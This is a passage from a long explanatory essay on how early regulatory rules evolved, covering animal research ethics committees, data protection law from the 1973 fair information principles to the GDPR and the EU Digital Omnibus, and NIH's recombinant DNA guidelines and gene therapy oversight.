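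The second committees agreed with the first about as often as if they had tossed a coin, but the result is slightly less damning than it seems. The committees had approved 98 percent of their own protocols, according to *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012). If that rate held for all 150 protocols, the first round contained about three refusals, too few to show whether a second committee would reject the same bad protocols. Most of the disagreement probably came from second committees judging strangers' work more harshly. They may have been more objective or known less about the laboratory.

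A more useful finding for anyone drafting a rule is that the committees in the Plous and Herzog study disagreed on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain to expect, the one aspect for which they had detailed criteria (Varga 2013, *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*). In an earlier study, Rebecca Dresser gave four invented protocols to 32 American committees. They too broadly agreed on the need to reduce pain, but agreed less on how to judge whether an experiment was justified.

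Critics blame the committees' membership. Hansen and colleagues used public records requests to get the rosters of 21 of the 25 institutions that received the most NIH money. On average, 67 percent of members were animal researchers, 15 percent were veterinarians, and 10 percent were outsiders. Animal researchers could usually win a vote without other members' support, and they chaired 93 percent of the committees. One university listed nobody in the compulsory outsider's seat. Co-author Alka Chandna worked for PETA, but anyone can check the rosters.

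Committees with different members might not vote differently. In Sweden, laypeople and animal welfare experts must fill half the seats, yet Swedish committees, like American ones, approved the great majority of applications. This weakens the claim that American approval rates are high because the committees are stacked.

Sweden also provides the best evidence for the defence that committees do their work by changing protocols, which approval rates don't show. Hau and colleagues, whose work Varga describes, reviewed the minutes of Swedish committee meetings from 1989 to 2000. Committees approved 18.1 percent of applications only after requiring changes, most of which made procedures less harmful to animals. Some of these projects had been approved before and were up for renewal, so committees were still raising their demands. Approval rates also leave out experiments that scientists never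 propose for fear of refusal, although nobody has counted those.

The defence is weaker on whether to use animals at all. Milford, De Clercq and colleagues (2025), in *How animal ethics committees make decisions*, reviewed 12 studies published since late 2012. Committee members said in surveys that they searched thoroughly for ways to replace animals, but discussion of replacement was sporadic in transcripts and application forms. Committees talked about harms more often than benefits, and some members reported instructions not to consider a study's social value. In one of the surveys, 98 percent of American respondents believed that their committee advanced animal welfare, but their belief is weak evidence that it did.

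Hansen and colleagues cite several federal audits and surveys of government inspectors, including a 2005 audit of the USDA's inspection programme, as evidence that committees frequently approve protocols that fall short of federal standards. Procedure improved at the Department of Veterans Affairs after it began collecting performance data from its research sites in 2011. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, found that the share of follow-up reviews that lapsed fell from 5.6 percent in 2011 to 2.7 percent in 2015. The share of lapses in which researchers kept working fell from 47 percent in 2012 to 7 percent in 2015.

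All of this rests on very little research. In *Evaluating IACUCs*, Budda and Pritt (2020) found more than a hundred publications that had assessed research oversight committees of several kinds, but only 17 evaluated IACUCs in the United States. Many used surveys or interviews, and they usually examined membership and the review process. Review has been compulsory for decades, yet Varga concluded that almost nobody knows how well animal ethics committees worldwide protect animals.

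On this evidence, the committees make some experiments less painful but rarely stop one. They seem to have settled into asking how scientists should use animals, while mostly leaving the scientists and their funders to decide whether to use them.

### Europe replaced its first law

A 1986 directive set common standards across what is now the European Union on matters such as animal care and needless repetition of experiments, but left each country to decide how to enforce them. In 2010 the EU replaced it with Directive 2010/63, which applied from January 2013. A public authority must now authorise each project after weighing its expected harms against its benefits. Researchers classify how severe the procedures will be before the project starts, and afterwards report how severe they were for each animal. The directive also covers cephalopods, such as octopuses and squid, because there is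 evidence that they can feel pain.

| | US Animal Welfare Act | US Public Health Service policy | EU Directive 2010/63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Animals** | Warm-blooded, except rats, mice and birds bred for research and most farm animals | All vertebrates | Vertebrates and cephalopods |
| **Applies to** | Laboratories using covered species | Research with Public Health Service money | Research in every member state |
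| **Who approves** | The institution's committee | The institution's committee | An authority designated by the state |
| **Weighing harm against benefit** | Not explicitly required | Must consider the work's relevance | Required |

Britain's 1986 law was a model for the new European directive, according to *The year of anniversaries*, a page by Understanding Animal Research, a group that defends such research. If that is right, the unchanging 1876 Act delayed reform by decades but did not weaken the law that eventually replaced it.

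Stricter wording did not always bring stricter decisions. Germany added animal welfare to its constitution in 2002, but a survey of its ethics committees and licensing authorities found that decisions changed little or not at all. Milford and colleagues describe a pilot study of Swedish decisions made after the directive, in which committees gave vague reasons and did not explain how they had weighed harm against benefit. The directive also lets countries keep stricter rules they already had in November 2010 but gives them little room to add new ones.

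### Less paperwork and fewer tests

American universities have tried in recent years to make the committees less burdensome to run. In 2017 COGR, an association of research universities, joined three other research groups in asking the USDA to stop requiring committees to review every approved protocol each year. The groups proposed a review at least every three years, matching the Public Health Service's schedule. The USDA adopted a three-year cycle in 2021.

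This change could be learning or erosion. Two agencies had been asking for the same thing on different schedules, and an annual form doesn't help animals if it changes nothing. But the people who did the paperwork were the ones who requested the change, and the case for it rested on the burden on researchers. There are so few studies of what the committees achieve that neither side could show whether the yearly review had been catching problems.

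Britain has kept its framework for overseeing animal research since leaving the EU. In June 2026, a minister presented changes to the 1986 Act as a way to keep existing standards working in domestic law (Hansard, *Draft Animal (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 (Amendment) Regulations 2026*, 2026). However, enforcement is more lenient than the law's wording suggests. In a February 2026 debate, an MP complained that "inspector advice" had been the only sanction in three-quarters of cases (Hansard, *Animals in Science Regulation Unit*, 2026).

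The recent moves that could stop whole classes of experiment have come from governments rather than review committees. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration published a plan to make animal studies the exception in drug safety testing within three to five years, starting with antibody drugs. That November the British government set dates for phasing out particular tests, including skin irritation tests by the end of 2026. Both relied on newer methods, such as cell cultures and computer models, which make it easier to give up animals. A regulator can drop its own requirement for an animal test, whereas a review committee can ask a company whether it considered an alternative but can hardly refuse a test that the regulator requires before a drug goes on sale.

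These targets are themselves early commitments, and one has already been dropped and revived. In 2019 Andrew Wheeler, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency, ordered the agency to cut its requests and funding for studies on mammals by 30 percent by 2025 and to end them by 2035, with exceptions only by special approval. Some environmental groups objected that the agency would lose evidence it needed to restrict dangerous chemicals. The agency dropped the deadlines under the next administration but kept working on other methods, and it took up the 2035 target again under Donald Trump's second administration.

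The IACUCs have outlasted seven presidents with little change to their basic design. Congress wrote the committees into two statutes, and thousands of people now work on them or for them. The agency's target did not survive one change of administration intact. It began as an instruction from Wheeler, the agency's head at the time, and its final deadline was sixteen years away, so it was easy for him to set and for his successors to drop.

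## What became of the first data protection rules?

In October 1970 the German state of Hesse passed what historians usually count as the world's first data protection law. It applied only to the state's own computer files and created a commissioner to supervise them. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, which required anyone keeping a computerised register of people to get a permit from a new Data Inspection Board. That July, a committee advising the US government set out five principles for handling personal records, and lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic later used much the same ideas.

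The American law of 1974 is still in force, but agencies have stretched its exceptions and the Supreme Court has narrowed its penalties. European governments, by contrast, moved from a treaty to a directive to a regulation with heavy fines, and are now arguing about whether to loosen it.

### Five principles for a few mainframes

The American committee started work in 1972 and published its findings in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, a report of the U.S. Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. According to *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, the committee's central contribution was a code built on five principles. The main American and European data protection laws contain rules derived from each principle.

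| Principle of 1973 | US Privacy Act (1974), for federal agencies | EU General Data Protection Regulation (2016) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may keep a secret system of personal records | Agencies publish a notice describing each system | Organisations tell people what they collect and why |
| People can find out what a record about them contains and how it is used | Right to see and copy one's record | Right of access |
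| People can stop information collected for one purpose from serving another without their consent | No disclosure without written consent, with about a dozen exceptions | New uses must be compatible with the original purpose or have their own legal basis |
| People can correct a record about them | Right to request an amendment | Right to rectification |
| Record-keepers make sure data are reliable for their intended use and guard against misuse | Duties of accuracy and security | Duties of accuracy and security, with fines |

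Following these principles took little effort in 1973. An agency with one computer centre could describe its files in a few pages, and few people would ask to see them. Managers wanted accurate records anyway. Only the third principle could have become burdensome, because it limited what an agency could do with information it already had. But combining two agencies' files meant shipping magnetic tapes and reconciling incompatible formats, and these difficulties already prevented most of what the principle forbade.

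The early costs were small even by the standards of the time. The Office of Management and Budget, the US president's budget office, had predicted that the Privacy Act would cost agencies $200 million to $300 million a year, but agencies reported spending about $37 million in the first year.

Sweden's permit requirement became harder to maintain as computers spread. The Data Inspection Board could examine each register while registers were rare. By 1982 there were far too many, and parliament kept the requirement only for the more sensitive ones. Most others needed only a simple registration.

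### The Privacy Act and its exceptions

Before 1974, American federal law gave people little control over their records. In a chapter that EPIC reproduces, the advisory committee wrote that the Freedom of Information Act, which opens government files to the public, "barely nods at the interest of the individual record subject". Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, a few months after the Watergate scandal forced Richard Nixon to resign. *History of the Privacy Act of 1974* lists the committee's report among the more significant influences on the act. Creative Computing (1976), a magazine for computer hobbyists, told readers that an agency asking for personal information now had to state its legal authority, whether people had to answer, and how it would use the answers.

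The Senate also wanted a privacy commission. *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, from the Senate Committee on Government Operations, describes a bill under which the commission would have studied the major data banks of government and private organisations and recommended changes to the law. President Gerald Ford opposed a separate oversight body, and Congress settled for a temporary study commission. That commission reported in 1977 that the Act had benefited the public less than expected, and then it closed. Oversight stayed with the budget office, even though both the office and the agencies it was supposed to oversee answer to the president.

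The most important exception, for "routine use", lets an agency disclose a record without consent for any purpose compatible with the one for which it collected the record. The agency decides for itself what is compatible and announces the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official gazette. Some agencies published blanket lists of routine uses that covered nearly all their files.

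Agencies soon used the exception. In 1977 the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which had published the five principles four years earlier, began comparing state welfare rolls with federal payrolls to find employees who were wrongly claiming benefits. Officials justified handing over the payroll files as a routine use. Catching fraud is a reasonable aim, but agencies hadn't collected the payroll data for that purpose. Computers had made such comparisons practical, so the third principle now restricted something agencies wanted to do, and officials got around it within a few years of the Act's passage. Congress regulated the practice in 1988. Agencies now need a written agreement for each comparison and have to let people contest the result before they lose benefits.

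The Act's scope also reflects the filing systems of its day. It mostly protects records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or identifying number. If staff find the same information by searching for a subject or date, much of the Act may not apply.

The Act's penalties also shrank. Stanmore Cooper, a pilot, had hidden his HIV diagnosis from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but disclosed it to the Social Security Administration to get disability benefits. The two agencies' investigators found him by comparing records on about 45,000 pilots. Cooper pleaded guilty to making a false statement, then sued over the disclosure of his medical information. In *FAA v. Cooper* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled five to three that "actual damages" under the Act cover only proven financial loss, so an agency that deliberately broke the Act would owe nothing to someone who suffered only distress.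 Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that distress is the usual harm from a breach of privacy.

A much larger dispute over the Act began in 2025. On the first day of his second term, Donald Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team, and ordered agencies to give it full access to their unclassified records as far as the law allowed. Unions and other groups sued. The Act allows injunctions only in disputes about seeing or correcting one's own file, so they had to bring their claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, a general law on agency conduct. Much of the argument was about the Privacy Act's exception for an agency's own employees who need a record to do their jobs.

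Judges reached different conclusions. In April, Ellen Hollander, a federal judge in Maryland, restricted DOGE's access to personal records at the Social Security Administration because the government had not shown why the team needed them. In June, the Supreme Court suspended her order while the case continued, with three justices dissenting. The same month, Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that the government's personnel office had probably broken the Act by opening its files to DOGE. In August, an appeals court threw out a separate injunction covering the Treasury, the Department of Education and the personnel office.

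The Privacy Act of 1974 still has some force, because a judge could use it to block something the government wanted to do. But the judges acted only after DOGE staff had begun entering the systems, and *Cooper* makes it hard for people whose records are in those systems to win compensation.

### How Europe's rules grew

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened Convention 108, the first binding data protection treaty, for signature in January 1981. Countries that joined had to write principles much like the American five into their own laws. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, encouraged governments to ratify the treaty and for most of the 1980s saw no need for anything more.

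Abraham Newman, a political scientist, argues in *Building Transnational Civil Liberties* (2008) that national data protection authorities changed the Commission's mind. The first laws had given rise to these authorities, and several could stop personal data from leaving the country. In 1989 the French authority let the carmaker Fiat send records on its French employees to Turin only after the company signed a contract promising to protect the data, because Italy still had no general data protection law. Several other member states had no law either, so the authorities could disrupt the single market the Commission was trying to build by blocking transfers to those countries. The Commission proposed a data protection directive in 1990.

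The obvious alternative explanations fit less well. Businesses mostly lobbied against the directive, and the Commission had put off legislating for years. The authorities had expertise, legal powers and a professional interest in stronger rules, which made them unusually effective advocates. The United States nearly created a similar body in 1974, but it would have had no power to block anything, and nobody can know whether it would have achieved as much.

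A court strengthened the rules in West Germany. The government planned a census for 1983 and wanted to let local officials use the answers to correct their population registers. Many people threatened a boycott. In December the Federal Constitutional Court struck down this use of the answers and recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people decide, in principle, who uses their data and for what. The judges reasoned that computers could combine trivial facts into a revealing profile, so no piece of personal data was harmless in itself. From then on, German lawmakers could not abandon the third principle by ordinary legislation. The US Supreme Court has never settled whether the American Constitution contains a comparable right.

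The EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995. The Directive required every member state to have an independent authority, and it generally let organisations send personal data outside the EU only if the destination gave it "adequate" protection. The second rule put pressure on other countries to pass similar laws, and by 2023 the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf counted 162 countries with data privacy laws. The United States resisted passing a general federal law and negotiated special arrangements for its companies. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first arrangement in 2015 and the second in 2020.

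Data protection then became harder to repeal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, legally binding since December 2009, includes a right to the protection of personal data and requires an independent authority to enforce it. In 2014 the Court of Justice relied partly on that right to annul a directive that made telephone and internet companies store records of everyone's communications.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the 1995 Directive in May 2018. It applies directly in every member state and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €1.2 billion for sending Europeans' data to the United States. The same year Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks.

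The written rules are the clearest ratchet so far, since each step from the treaty to the GDPR widened or tightened them. This doesn't show that independent authorities alone were responsible, because Europe also had the German court, the single market and a recent memory of how dictatorships had used personal files, and comparing two places cannot separate these causes.

### What consent notices do

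The third principle lets people agree to new uses of their data. Requests for consent would have been fairly unusual in 1973. People now get them every day on the web, and there is good evidence that their answers are often a poor guide to what they want.

Part of the problem is that privacy policies take so long to read. In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found that a typical one took about ten minutes to read. From these times and estimates of how many different sites Americans visited, they calculated that reading every policy once a year would take each internet user around 200 hours. Nationally, that time would have been worth about $781 billion a year. Nobody was going to do this, so companies could publish complete and truthful policies without informing many people.

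The GDPR was supposed to make consent more meaningful by requiring it to be freely given and as easy to withdraw as to give. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues collected the designs of 680 consent pop-ups, built with the five leading software tools, from the 10,000 most popular websites in the United Kingdom. Only 11.8 percent met three minimum conditions that the researchers took from European law: visitors had to agree by an explicit act, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional box could be ticked in advance. Half the pop-ups had no button for refusing everything.

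They also ran an experiment in which 40 people browsed with an extension that showed them different pop-ups. Removing the refusal button from the first screen raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but a much larger study also found that the design of a notice affects consent. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), Christine Utz and colleagues varied the notices on a German website with more than 80,000 visitors. When visitors had to tick a box for each purpose themselves, fewer than one in a thousand agreed to everything.

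Refusing cookies may not help much either. Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues, in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), used software to click through the notices on about 97,000 websites popular in the EU. Among the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4 percent probably collected data after the software had refused. The figure is uncertain because the researchers used machine learning to guess what each cookie was for, and some guesses will have been wrong.

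Consent notices are a clear case of a procedure that survived while losing much of its purpose. They are far more common than they were in 1973, companies spend money on them, and an industry sells the pop-ups. Yet the design of the notice often determines whether people consent, even under the same regulation that was used to fine Meta.

### Have the rules outlived their design?

Some critics think the problem lies in the early laws' assumptions, not just in badly designed pop-ups. Those laws assumed that an identifiable organisation kept a file on an identifiable person for a known purpose. Nadezhda Purtova, a legal scholar, argued in *The Law of Everything* (2018) that this is no longer true. As sensors spread and analysis improves, almost any information can relate to an identifiable person, even weather data if a city uses it to predict how people in a street will behave. A law that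 imposes demanding duties on all information would be impossible to follow or enforce consistently. On this view, the broad definition of "personal data" protects people less each year because authorities have to ignore most of what it covers.

Strict rules can also have drawbacks that nobody notices at first. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and found, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Many of the lost apps may have had few users or poor privacy practices, and the app counts don't measure how much privacy people gained. Still, a rule that had cost a government computer centre almost nothing was now expensive for software developers.

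Some opponents of deregulation accept part of the complaint. The technologist Berjon, in the September 2026 report *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, agrees that Europe's rules have become complex faster than they have become useful. But Berjon argues that companies invest more readily where the rules are dependable, and that most of the changes now before EU lawmakers would work against their stated aims.

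### The Digital Omnibus as a test

Those changes are part of the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. Supporters said the package would save €5 billion by 2029, Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. According to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, the package would change the definition of personal data and, subject to conditions, let companies rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI systems on such data. Legitimate interest is an existing legal basis in the GDPR that lets an organisation use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the interests of the people concerned.

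Suppose a hospital pseudonymises its records by replacing patients' names with code numbers, keeps the key, and sends the records to a research company. The hospital can still identify every patient, but the company may have no realistic way to do so. If so, the records would not be personal data in the company's hands under the Commission's new definition, which IAPP (2026), a professional association for privacy specialists, quotes in full. The GDPR would not apply to what the company did with them. This would hold even if the company might later pass the records to someone who could identify the patients.

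The Commission presented this as an update in line with a September 2025 judgment of the Court of Justice on pseudonymised data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, disagreed in a joint opinion in February 2026. They supported the package's general aims but wanted the new definition removed. They also objected to a clause that would have let the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because the Commission could then determine the law's scope.

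The governments sided with the regulators within weeks. On 20 February, the country chairing the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, circulated the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). The text deleted the new definition and gave the Board the job of writing guidance on pseudonymisation. France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to another solution, according to government comments published in Table.Media's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026).

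This is close to what a theory of lock-in would predict. The authorities that the early laws created defended the scope of the law they enforce and gained more influence over it. Their interest in the outcome bothered supporters of the narrower definition, though it doesn't make the authorities' argument wrong. Truth on the Market complained in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) that the body enforcing the law would now help decide where it applies. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, called the Council's retreat a step in entirely the wrong direction.

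The defeat was only partial. Under the compromise text, pseudonymised data still might not be personal "for certain entities", but this idea now appeared in a recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law, rather than in the binding articles. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that a draft from 2 October still let certain recipients treat pseudonymised data as non-personal, subject to added safeguards.

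Constitutional law also limited what reformers could ask for. In written comments from January, in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), one government proposed taking small firms, low-risk processing and some non-commercial activities out of the GDPR, but only as far as the EU's primary law and international law allowed. Primary law includes the Charter, which ordinary legislation cannot override. Germany attached the same condition to its comments in March, in the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026). In late September it still held up a vote to propose exempting certain companies, charities and individuals. Observers told Ströbele Romero that the idea was unrealistic.

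### Where the rules did give way

On 21 October the member states agreed on a negotiating position, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced as a simplification. The position left the definition of personal data unchanged, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. But it kept the change for AI training, which bears directly on the third principle of 1973, because someone who posted a message to friends in 2010 did not write it to train a language model.

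People disagree about how much protection would remain. Under the February text, a company relying on legitimate interest still had to meet all of the GDPR's usual conditions. Training data could accidentally include sensitive information, such as health data, provided the company tried to avoid collecting it and removed what it found. If removal would mean rebuilding the model, the company could instead keep the information out of the model's outputs. The October position added a reference to people's right to object. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb dismisses these safeguards because the right to object already applies. It reads the new article as assuming that an AI company's interest outweighs everyone else's, including people who have never used its products.

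That may overstate the effect, since courts would still have to interpret the article alongside the rest of the GDPR and the Charter. But several governments also had doubts. Ströbele Romero reports that Spain wanted companies to keep justifying their use of personal data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected to adding a special rule for one technology to a law that had avoided technology-specific rules.

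The Council also rejected the most direct attempt to fix consent notices. The Commission had proposed letting people set their preferences once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to respect them. Germany and France opposed this because they feared it would harm European businesses (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). The Council instead kept the older cookie rules and exempted more cookies from consent, including those used for audience measurement. So an ineffective procedure can gain defenders too, if enough businesses depend on it for income. Germany still voted against the final position, along with Austria and Estonia, partly because it had wanted the Commission to study the effects first.

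According to noyb, the Commission used a fast-track procedure and did not assess the effect on fundamental rights. The lack of such an assessment makes it harder to call the loosening a result of learning. The arguments for change have been mainly about cost and competition. Aura Salla, a centre-right Finn and one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the proposal, says Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Her Social Democratic counterpart, Marina Kaljurand, says she will accept no compromise on data protection.

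Almost all of Parliament's political groups criticised the plans early in 2026, Ermert reports in *Digital "Omnibus"*. The draft report that Salla and Kaljurand presented in July would have strengthened some privacy safeguards and undone part of the proposed easing of the rules, according to MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus*. Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, had already called on Parliament and the Council to reject the whole package in its *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

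Parliament planned to agree on its position in February 2027, and it can't start negotiating with the Council until it does. That date now looks doubtful. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' organisation, reported in *Digital Omnibus* on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's talks had paused over a split in its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, to which Salla belongs. Until the two institutions agree, the GDPR keeps its current wording, and so do the cookie rules that both the Commission and the Council wanted to change.

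## What became of the safety rules for genetic engineering?

Some of the biologists who pioneered recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, in the early 1970s feared that they would accidentally make a dangerous microbe. In 1974 they asked colleagues around the world to pause certain experiments. That request led to American rules that were strict for about three years, and by 1982 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had lifted most of them. Europe wrote its rules into law later, made them stricter, and did not vote to loosen them for many crops until June 2026.

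### From a pause to a rulebook

In 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to raise the risks of genetic engineering with the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government. The Academy set up a seven-member panel under the biochemist Paul Berg. The panel recommended a pause in some experiments, an advisory committee at NIH, and an international conference on the risks, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The pause covered work such as giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics they did not already resist. Few laboratories could use the technique yet, so most scientists gave up nothing by agreeing.

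In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and voted to replace the pause with safety rules. The new NIH committee, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), spent most of the year turning their outline into detailed Guidelines, which NIH issued in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, then NIH's director, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by then the Asilomar agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists". This was one reason he issued the Guidelines before completing an environmental review, even though he knew opponents might accuse NIH of breaking the law.

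The Guidelines required both physical and biological containment, matched to the supposed risk of the experiment. Physical containment had four levels, from an ordinary laboratory bench to a sealed suite with airlocks and filtered air. Biological containment depended on the organism that carried the DNA. Most researchers used *E. coli* K-12, a laboratory strain of gut bacteria, and for riskier work they needed weakened versions that would almost certainly die outside the laboratory.

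An experiment's place on these scales depended largely on where the DNA came from. Monkey DNA required stronger precautions than frog DNA because any viruses hidden in it seemed more likely to infect people. In some cases, a scientist could use a weaker strain to make up for a less secure laboratory. The Guidelines also banned a few kinds of experiments, including any deliberate release of a modified organism into the environment.

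NIH could enforce the Guidelines only through its grants. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies chose to follow them.

### Frozen for two and a half years

Fredrickson thought the Guidelines needed revising within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who could have told them how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. Johnson estimated that about 80 percent of recombinant DNA studies used K-12, so this mistake affected most of the field.

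The text promised frequent revision but gave no procedure for it. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, argues in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that proposals for change may therefore have looked like violations of an unchangeable code. The omission was partly deliberate, since Fredrickson had avoided the formal procedures of a regulatory agency because he thought they would make the rules harder to update. Without a procedure, however, opponents could attack a revision as improper whatever its scientific merits, as most of the critics did at NIH's first hearing on the changes.

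NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee began revising the Guidelines in January 1977. NIH published a draft that September, held a two-day hearing in December, and then met with specialists in viruses and plant diseases. It published another draft in July 1978 and held another hearing in September. Meanwhile, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research, and Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all of it. NIH released the revised Guidelines in December 1978, nearly two years after the revision began.

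The revision included a procedure for making further changes. NIH had to publish any proposal at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the director then decided. The department also added 14 members to the RAC, six of whom were not biologists. NIH then reissued the whole text four times between January 1980 and April 1982, with smaller amendments in between.

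| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| **June 1976** | First Guidelines, with no procedure for revising them |
| **January 1979** | Revision takes effect, exempting many experiments and lowering containment for others |
| **January 1980** | Lower containment for much K-12 work, and many researchers need only notify a local committee |
| **November 1980** | Lower containment for work with additional host organisms |
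| **July 1981** | Work with K-12 and a few other hosts becomes exempt |
| **April 1982** | Simpler rules for what remains, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

If Johnson's estimate is right, the July 1981 exemption alone covered roughly four-fifths of experiments. The evidence for the exemption was mostly about the K-12 strain of E. coli. Specialists shared what they knew about the strain at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. Decades in the laboratory had left it poorly suited to the human gut, and volunteers who swallowed it soon stopped excreting it.

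NIH also ran a direct test, in which Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues put DNA from polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. They reported in 1979 that the live bacteria had not infected the animals. These findings gave much weaker support for exempting the few other hosts that NIH added to the list in July 1981 than for exempting K-12.

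Researchers might have gotten the evidence sooner under looser rules. Fredrickson later wrote that the Asilomar scheme "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Opponents of the research also went to court to stop the polyoma test, but a judge refused them in March 1978. A precaution strict enough to prevent people from measuring the danger can stay in force for lack of evidence against it.

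### Did the scientists learn, or just get impatient?

By 1981, some of the people who had called for caution in 1974 wanted to end the compulsory rules. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. A working group of the RAC disagreed. In February 1982 the RAC voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed compulsory and still required NIH or a local committee to review certain experiments in advance.

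Most of the loosening seems to reflect what scientists learned about the risks. The case for it relied partly on infection specialists, who had less to gain from looser rules than the molecular biologists did. NIH made its broadest exemption for the organism it knew most about, and it took public comments before changing the rules. But the 1976 Guidelines did not specify what findings would justify looser rules, so nobody can check the decisions against a standard set beforehand.

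Other pressures were also growing. Companies such as Genentech were preparing to manufacture drugs with the technique, and in 1980 the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered life forms. Congress had lost interest in regulating the research, so NIH risked less by relaxing its rules. The Falmouth workshop took place three years before the patent ruling, which makes it slightly less likely that commercial pressure produced the evidence.

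Nobody has since traced an outbreak to K-12 carrying recombinant DNA. After so many experiments, this is fair evidence that accidents such as infections among laboratory workers are uncommon, but weak evidence about a very rare disaster. The precautions also seem to have slowed research only modestly. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed it by two or three years at most.

Critics mainly objected to who had made the decisions and how they had framed the question. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had reduced a broad public question to a technical one about laboratory hazards, which they could then answer themselves. The Asilomar organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda.

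Biological weapons and the genetic treatment of patients both came up again. In June 1982 the RAC considered banning the use of recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons, but decided that a 1972 treaty already covered it. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation on two patients in Italy and Israel who had thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. NIH penalised his existing grants and made it harder for him to get new ones for three years. These penalties are good evidence that the remaining rules still bound people.

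Even if the evidence on K-12 supports the committee's decision, the critics have a point about how it was made. NIH was judging research that it also paid for, which gave outsiders little reason to trust the process. Walters mostly defends it, but he concedes that the organisers invited a narrow group to Asilomar and that there are good arguments for separating oversight from funding.

### The committee finds a new job

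By 1982 the RAC had little laboratory work left to review. It turned to gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. A presidential commission had suggested a revised RAC as one possible overseer of the field. In 1985 a working group of the committee listed the points researchers should address in a proposal, and in 1990 doctors at NIH treated the first patient in an approved trial.

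This was a benign case of conversion, at least at first. The RAC already had staff, met in public and published its records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, reviewed the same trials in private. But once the FDA had built its own expertise, researchers had to satisfy two federal bodies. In 1996 NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. The American Society for Microbiology and others objected. According to a timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), the committee continued as an advisory body from 1997, and only the FDA could approve trials.

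Two years later Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a fairly mild form of an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. The RAC had approved the trial in 1995, while it still had that power, so its demotion does not explain his death. But the inquiries that followed revealed that researchers had widely ignored NIH's rule that they immediately report serious side effects to the agency. When NIH asked teams using the same type of virus for their records, it received 691 such reports, of which the teams had filed only 39 on time.

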